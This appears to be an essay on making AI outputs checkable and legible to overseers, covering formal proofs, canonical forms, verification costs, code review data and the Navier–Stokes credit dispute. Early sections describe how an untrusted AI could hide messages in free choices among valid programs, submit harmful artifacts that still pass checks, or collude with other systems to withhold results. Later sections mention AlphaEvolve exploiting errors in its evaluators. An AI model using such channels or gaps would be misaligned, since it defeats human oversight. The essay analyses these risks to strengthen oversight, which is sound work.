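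Twenty bits is very little, but fifty such programs carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 200 letters. If Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis left one free yes-or-no choice per line, its 17 million lines could hold a little over 2 megabytes, as much text as several novels.

Besides carrying hidden messages, valid programs can differ in behavior that the specification doesn't cover. Suppose that one valid program in a million has a harmful side effect. A valid program picked at random would almost certainly be harmless in this way, but a system that could identify a harmful one could submit it every time and still pass the check. Overseers therefore can't estimate the risk from the share of valid programs that are harmful.

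When a specification has only one solution, the system can't choose among artifacts that would pass. Factoring RSA-260 has two solutions if the primes can be listed in either order, so the system controls one bit. If the overseer requires the smaller prime first, only one solution remains. The system can still decide whether and when to submit the factors, but it can't choose what they are.

An overseer can remove some of the choices in how a program is written by requiring a *canonical* form, a standard way of writing each one. The overseer's own software could rename all variables, delete comments and put the terms of every sum in alphabetical order. This would reduce the 20 additions to one version. It would not remove deeper choices, such as which of two sorting methods to use, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always do the same thing.

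Another proposal is to accept only the shortest valid artifact, and the first in alphabetical order if several have the same length. This leaves exactly one acceptable artifact, but the overseer has to know that nothing shorter would work. For an artifact of $L$ bits, there are $2^L - 1$ shorter strings to rule out. At 100 bytes, or 800 bits, that is more than $10^{240}$ strings.

A proof could sometimes rule out all shorter artifacts at once. But the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that such proofs soon reach a limit for programs, even when the specification is as simple as "print this exact string". For any consistent formal system of the usual kind, there is a length beyond which it cannot prove any particular program to be the shortest for its string. In practice, overseers would have to settle for the shortest artifact anyone has found. They could ask several AI systems to compete,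 as Barstad suggests, but the systems might all miss a shorter one or agree not to submit it. The shortest program may also be very slow or hard to read.

For proofs, overseers have the simpler option of deleting the file once the kernel has checked it and keeping only the verdict. The system then controls at most one bit per theorem, because it can only supply a proof or withhold it. This would suit the Signal project well, because human programmers had already written libsignal and the AI agents supplied proofs about it. Their choice among valid proofs doesn't affect what the library does.

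Once a proof is discarded, nobody can learn from it or check it again. When developers found the faults in Lean's kernel in July 2026, people who had kept their proofs could run them through a repaired version. Someone who had kept only the verdict would have had to ask for a new proof. Instead of discarding a proof, an overseer could store it where only checking software can open it. Discarding doesn't work at all when people need the artifact itself, such as a new program they want to run.

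### Tasks without an adequate specification

For some tasks, such as designing a safe drug, people can't specify a good result in a form that a machine can check. If an AI system proposes a new medicine, the molecule is an artifact, and chemists can check its structure and purity. But its safety depends on what it does in millions of different bodies, over years and alongside other medicines.

Clinical trials test this directly, but they measure a sample. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 5,000. The chance that a trial with 3,000 patients sees no case is

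$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{5000}\right)^{3000} \approx 0.55.$$

If ten million people then take the drug, about 2,000 will have the reaction. Regulators accept some risk of this kind and keep collecting reports after approval. The risk is harder to judge when the designer is untrusted, because the designer could choose a molecule whose harm appears only after a typical trial has ended.

In public policy, people also disagree about what they want. A government could ask for a plan that lowers the official unemployment rate, and the plan could do this by changing who counts as unemployed. The government could rule that out, but it would still have to decide how much inflation or public debt to accept in return for lower unemployment, and voters disagree about that. A formal specification can record the decision only after people have made it. A computer model of the economy may also stop being accurate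 when people change their behaviour in response to the policy.

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, may be the hardest case. Suppose people ask a very capable system for a method of training an honest successor. The method can be a readable program, and a proof might show that the program always finishes and uses the stated data. That proof would not tell people whether the successor will be honest in situations nobody has tested, which is what they want to know. Proving that would require a definition of honesty that applies to the internal workings of a neural network.

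Some parts of the work are easier to check than others. For example, researchers can hide a known fault in a model and test whether a new inspection tool finds it. If it does, the tool can find the kinds of faults people know how to plant. That is useful, but the tool may still miss the faults a more capable system would have. People have to judge the rest of the work by its arguments, much as they would judge a policy essay.

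### Can people specify the physical and social world?

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that people should not expect strong proofs about what AI systems will do in the physical world. He was answering proposals like that of Tegmark and Omohundro, and his case rests on four difficulties:

- A proof is about symbols, and real objects may not behave as the symbols do.
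- The most worrying threats from AI involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that are too complex to model in enough detail.
- Even with a good model, nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough.
- AI systems able to overcome these problems would probably arrive too late, since they would already be dangerous.

For the DNA synthesis machine in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, engineers could prove that the software refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. Current methods are well able to prove this, because the claim is only about comparing strings of letters. But to prove that the machine will never make anything dangerous, engineers would need to know what every other sequence does in a living body.

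The main statement of the opposing view appeared three months before Dickson's essay but addresses the problem he raises. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the actions meet the specification according to the model. The guarantee is always relative to the model, and it can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm is impossible.

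Their best answer to Dickson is that a model can be cautious without being detailed. A car travelling at speed $v$ that slows down at a constant rate $a$ stops after a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Engineers can work out a safe stopping distance without knowing the exact grip of the road. If a car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes achieve a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared, it will stop within 40 metres. A controller that always leaves 40 metres is therefore safe in any combination of road, tyres and weather that allows that deceleration.

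On ice, the same car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared and need 200 metres to stop. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption would be false. Engineers can add a sensor that measures grip and make the car slow down before the assumption fails. This works because they know which quantity matters and there is time to react to it. Nobody has a list of the quantities that matter for a new pathogen or a campaign of political persuasion, so Dickson's objection remains strong in those cases.

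Errors in a world model are more dangerous when the AI system planning against it is highly capable. The system could settle on plans that look safe only because the model is wrong about them, just as AlphaEvolve exploited errors in its evaluators. A model that predicts the results of ordinary plans well may therefore be unreliable for the plans the system submits.

Dalrymple also set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to develop the approach. The most convincing demonstrations since 2024 have been in software. AlphaProof Code comes from a different group but has the same three parts, with the definitions of AArch64 as the world model, Signal's security properties as the specification and Lean's kernel as the verifier. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is working with Signal and the Lean Focused Research Organization on a related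 project, Signal Shot, which Lean (2026) describes as a public moonshot to verify the Signal protocol.

These results show that AI can make it much easier to prove that a large program meets a demanding specification, which is one part of the programme. They have little bearing on Dickson's main objection, because engineers design processors to follow a written description and treat a chip that doesn't match it as faulty. Nobody designed cells or economies to match a model, so scientists have to discover how they behave, and often find exceptions. Even for software, there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's programs, Chaudhuri told WIRED in remarks that The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reprints.

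The DeepMind team hopes to apply its method to medical device firmware and power grid software next, according to ETV Bharat. For an insulin pump, agents might prove that the software never delivers more than the maximum dose a doctor has entered. A doctor would still have to decide what maximum is safe for the patient and revise it as the patient's weight, diet and health changed.

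## What the requirement costs those who adopt it

If the company that makes the insulin pump adopts an artifact requirement, its engineers have to put the control software into a form that a machine can check. They may have to reject a neural network that controls blood sugar better than any program people can read. Someone has to read whatever passes the check, and the company can't use AI for tasks whose results can't be put into a checkable form. There are good figures for how much work the proofs and the reading take, but much weaker ones for lost performance and abandoned tasks.

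### The bill for a formal proof

OpenAI reports that its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 88 hours after the first of them started, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean and verify it. Formalisation and verification added about 19 per cent to the time.

The formalisation may have added much more or much less than 19 per cent to the bill. The search used an internal model more capable than Astra and on the order of 10,000 agents at once, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of agents that worked on the formalisation. If 10,000 agents searched for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 agent-hours. The formalisation would have taken 170,000 agent-hours with the same number of agents, but only 1,700 with 100 agents, or 0.2 per cent of the search's total. An hour of the internal model may also cost more than an hour of Astra.

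The total is uncertain too. The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens (fragments of text) while solving the problem. NPR used OpenAI's prices for its most advanced public model to estimate that this cost $6 million to $10 million, or $15 million to $20 million including the other problems the agents attempted. OpenAI's own costs could be quite different, since these are customer prices for a different model. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown calls the process "very expensive" but adds that such costs tend to fall.

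Other proofs have been far cheaper. On his weblog, Willison (2026) describes ten mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean files around the end of July. OpenAI said each result had cost less than $2,000 in tokens, but Willison points out that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it tried 100 problems to solve ten, each solution cost up to $20,000 when the failed attempts are included.

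### What the same work cost people

Before AI systems could write proofs, only a few software projects had the resources to write them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives two well-known examples. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proofs that the code meets its specification take about 165,000 lines. CompCert, a verified compiler, has about 6,000 lines of compiler code and 32,000 lines of proof.

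*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) puts the original correctness proof of the seL4 microkernel at 20 person-years. Other figures differ because they count different things. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts about 25 person-years for the design, documentation, code and proof, including new tools, and estimates that a second attempt would take fewer than 10. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives about 12 person-years and $350 per line of code, which comes to roughly $3 million.

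According to *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), an earlier, unverified kernel called Pistachio, which university researchers built under similar conditions, cost between a half and a third as much per line as the verified kernel seL4. Verification seems to have doubled or tripled the cost per line, though seL4 also involved more experiments with kernel design.

The length of a program is a poor guide to how much work it takes to verify. *Rely-guarantee Reasoning about Concurrent Memory Management* (2023) reports that about 400 lines of C from Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, took about 26 person-months to verify. That is around 15 lines a month, while the seL4 kernel, which took 20 person-years, averaged 36. The Zephyr code was harder because several tasks can use it at once, so the proof has to cover every way their steps might interleave.

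*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, cites studies of the seL4 kernel which found that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, and that the length grows with the square of the size of the property being proved. If this holds elsewhere, a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. Each requirement an overseer adds to close a loophole would then take more work than the last.

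Engineers can avoid some of this cost by dividing a system into parts. If they can split one large property into ten equal ones and prove each separately, the total work falls from $S^2$ to

$$10 \times \left(\frac{S}{10}\right)^2 = \frac{S^2}{10},$$

plus the work of proving that the parts fit together. They can also prove a new property of a simpler description that they have already linked to the code. Klein and colleagues did this when they proved that seL4 keeps information confidential. It took 40.7 person-months, and they estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

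A proof also needs maintenance. Donaldson reports that adding one feature to seL4 led to about a person-year of re-verification. With tools that find proofs automatically, just renaming a variable can make a proof fail. Engineers at Amazon Web Services found that this fragility grew with their code until it delayed releases.

Formal mathematics was similarly slow. In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, Bernstein (2025) quotes a 2008 benchmark of one week of work per textbook page, or $150 at an outsourced wage, and a 2014 estimate that an expert could formalise half a page to a page in a long, uninterrupted day. He was faster himself, spending a few weeks per paper on the formal proofs for four papers. The rest of the work on those papers took about a year in total. For two other papers, he thinks he would first need a few months each to add background material to a library.

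At a week per page, formalizing OpenAI's 166-page manuscript would have taken one person more than three years, and probably longer because it is research rather than a textbook. Astra took 17 hours. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that producing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, and Donaldson dates the change to the AI models of late 2025. He now works on verified software with AI, so he has a stake in that view, but the 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal support it. Writing and reviewing specifications is likely to become a larger share of the work, as it did in that project.

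### When the readable solution is worse

Excluding opaque solutions has sometimes made the result no worse. FunSearch's record cap set, for example, came from a readable program. But in the problem about a function's convolution with itself, insisting on the one-line formula would have meant accepting a result about 4 per cent worse than the one from the table of step heights.

Researchers have also compared programs and formulas with the neural networks they were derived from. In 2018 Abhinav Verma and colleagues trained a network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for a short program that imitated it. The program was slower on the training track, but it drove more smoothly and did better on tracks that weren't used in training. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues extracted a formula for the concentration of dark matter from a neural network and reported that it predicted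 unfamiliar data better than the network did.

In both cases, people gave up some performance under familiar conditions and gained some under new ones. A company that tests only under familiar conditions would see the loss but not the gain. But people publish such comparisons mostly for tasks where a short program might perform well. Nobody has a readable program that recognises objects in photographs nearly as well as a neural network, so requiring one for that task would mean giving up most of the performance.

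There is less evidence about how much performance an evolved program loses if it has to be short, and the published FunSearch tests provide none. Researchers could run the same search twice, with the same evaluator, language model and number of samples, and limit the program to 20 lines in only one of the runs. The difference in score would show how much performance the limit sacrificed on that problem. They would have to test comprehension separately.

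### Reading time

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) stud...

Correction of the draft above, in full:

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The researchers measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague can review before merging. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026.

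The company reached its target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The following table applies the reported shares to a starting volume of 100 pull requests, assuming that the shares cover the same period as the growth in volume.

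| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes without a human comment rose from 61 to 245. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had little time for the extra work, though some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

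The company saw no obvious damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and they did not open noticeably more bug fixes after merging AI-written code. He et al. warn that these measures miss many defects and don't measure how easy the code is to maintain. They also can't show whether anyone still understands the code, and a legibility rule is meant to protect that understanding.

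AI reviewers may not reduce the pressure on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that those who used AI for reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and developers with the most to review may be the most likely to ask AI for help. More worryingly for legibility, half of those who answered the question said reviewing code had become less useful for learning new approaches, and 28 per cent disagreed.

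### Tasks left undone

The company's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much output it would have lost under a strict rule. If it had merged only changes with a written human comment, and its reviewers had written no more comments than they did, it would have merged 65 changes for every 310 it actually merged in April 2026, a loss of nearly four-fifths. This is a high estimate, because reviewers could have spent less time on silent approvals and developers could have submitted fewer, more important changes.

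The requirement also excludes tasks that lack an adequate specification, and some where people have good evidence that an opaque system works. Suppose a neural network finds 90 of every 100 tumours on scans and the best readable program finds 80. A hospital can measure both rates on past patients, but the requirement would make it use the program and miss ten more tumours per hundred. The requirement is hard to defend here, unless the hospital suspects that the network will behave differently on new patients than it did on past ones.

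An overseer can limit the requirement to work where a hidden fault would do great harm. A proof that costs $3 million, about as much as seL4 did, pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $1 billion failure by more than 0.3 percentage points. For a web page that an engineer can restore in a minute, even a cheap proof may not be worthwhile. This calculation is difficult to apply to very capable AI systems, because people have little basis for estimating the chance of a failure or its cost.

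### Why legibility is likely to go first

Machine checking is getting much faster, while people still read at about the same speed as they did in 2008. In 2008 people needed a week to formalise a textbook page, and in 2026 an AI system formalised a long research paper in less than a day. One kernel then checked the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in just over three minutes.

Suppose a company pays $10,000 to have a piece of software proved correct and another $10,000 for engineers to study it. If proofs become ten times cheaper, the total falls to $11,000, and the engineers' study makes up 91 per cent of it. A manager who wants to save money will look at the study first. Customers can also confirm that a proof passes, but they can't easily tell whether anyone at the company understood the program. A developer under pressure will therefore tend to keep the proof and drop legibility.

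Some companies have already dropped human review of code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction to AI agents at the software company StrongDM that code "must not be reviewed by humans". OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, which maintains an operating system, require human review of every change.

Developers have some reasons of their own to keep software readable, since their engineers may have to repair it at short notice. They can also save time by reading only some parts. In the Signal project, for example, they could read the specifications and skip the proofs. A rule that names the parts people must understand would take less work to follow than one that covers everything, so developers would have less reason to evade it. AI explanations might also make reading easier, but only if readers can tell when an explanation describes a different program.

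### The race over Navier–Stokes

Competition adds to this pressure, as the dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes result shows. In August 2026 Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI tools, including OpenAI's, to prove that fluids without viscosity can break down under a smooth external force. This is the forced version of the Euler problem, a step towards Navier–Stokes. According to Scientific American, they then began working through the proof step by step to write it up so that other researchers could understand it.

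Buckmaster and Alpöge published earlier than they wanted to. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that Buckmaster announced the Euler result the night before OpenAI announced Navier–Stokes. He alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress during the previous week and adopted their method. He said OpenAI had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for its rival Anthropic. Buckmaster told NPR there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI, or perhaps its agents, knew more about the work than the company admitted. He said OpenAI's haste had forced him to release papers he wasn't happy with, though he thought the introduction contained all the key ideas.

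OpenAI agrees that rumours prompted its effort, which began on 1 September. It says it contacted the pair only after its proof had passed the Lean check, and offered a joint announcement that recognised their priority. It says it then learned that they had solved the forced Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. According to the company, neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and nobody accessed the pair's user data for the project. The company says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely.

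Howlett reports that OpenAI's solution to Navier–Stokes uses a method similar to the pair's, but that its solution to the Euler problem is completely different. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, denies trying to take credit from Alpöge for his own work and apologises for one remark. The Next Web had not verified either side's account of the private conversations.

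The published evidence doesn't settle who is right, and the artifacts can't either, because a valid proof contains no reliable record of where its ideas came from. *A Modest Proposal* argues that people should start asking exactly how OpenAI obtained its result, as well as whether it is correct or understandable. Dated prompts and logs would help establish how it was obtained, and OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all the prompts it had used.

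Whichever account is true, both sides released Lean-checked proofs before writing good explanations of them. Each had reason to fear losing credit by waiting. OpenAI also lost little by publishing a manuscript that few people could follow, since Lei and Ren later did much of the explaining. A company that sells unreadable software can't expect outside experts to explain it, especially if the code is secret.

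Having to explain a result before publishing it could have made the race worse by giving rivals more time to hear about it. A core question of trust in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. A mathematician who needs AI help to understand a proof may have to upload it to a company that is working on the same problem.

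### Rules that would bind competitors

A legibility rule is easier to keep if nobody gains by breaking it. Mathematicians could reduce the advantage of rushing out an unexplained proof by letting authors register a proof without revealing it. An author would publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short string calculated from the proof file, and then have perhaps three months to write an explanation. Once the file was public, anyone could recalculate the string and confirm that the author had the file when the hash was published. This would work only if mathematicians agreed to use the registration date when deciding who proved a result first, and to disregard it for authors who never supplied a readable explanation.

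Prizes are a weak incentive for large companies. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for its $1 million prize leave time for mathematicians to understand a proof, but OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize. NPR's lowest estimate of the solution's cost is $6 million.

Journals could ask for more explanation without adding to referees' total work. Bernstein argues that referees who receive a computer-checked proof can worry much less about errors, and they could spend the time saved on the explanation. But a company can avoid a journal's requirements by publishing on its own website. On 11 September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI then set up an advisory group to help review and communicate new results, but said that the group would not advise it on the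 pace of its internal work.

Buyers have more influence over software because they can make legibility a condition of a contract. Every bidder then has to include the cost in its price. Governments and companies already pay for assurance of this kind. Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code for one of the higher levels of Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products. At that rate, conventional certification of seL4 would have cost about $8.7 million, more than the estimates for its proof. A hospital buying insulin pumps could require that its own engineers be able to understand how the software limits a dose.

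Regulation could also cover systems that a developer uses internally and never sells, though inspectors would need access to them and developers could move the work to another country. The rule would have to define understanding. If it required only that a person approve each artifact, a company could comply by having staff approve thousands of them without comment. Inspectors could instead choose a few artifacts at random, make a small change to each and ask the responsible engineers to predict the effect before running it. The engineers would need to work without help from the AI system that wrote the code, and the company would have to stop using any artifact that none of them could explain.
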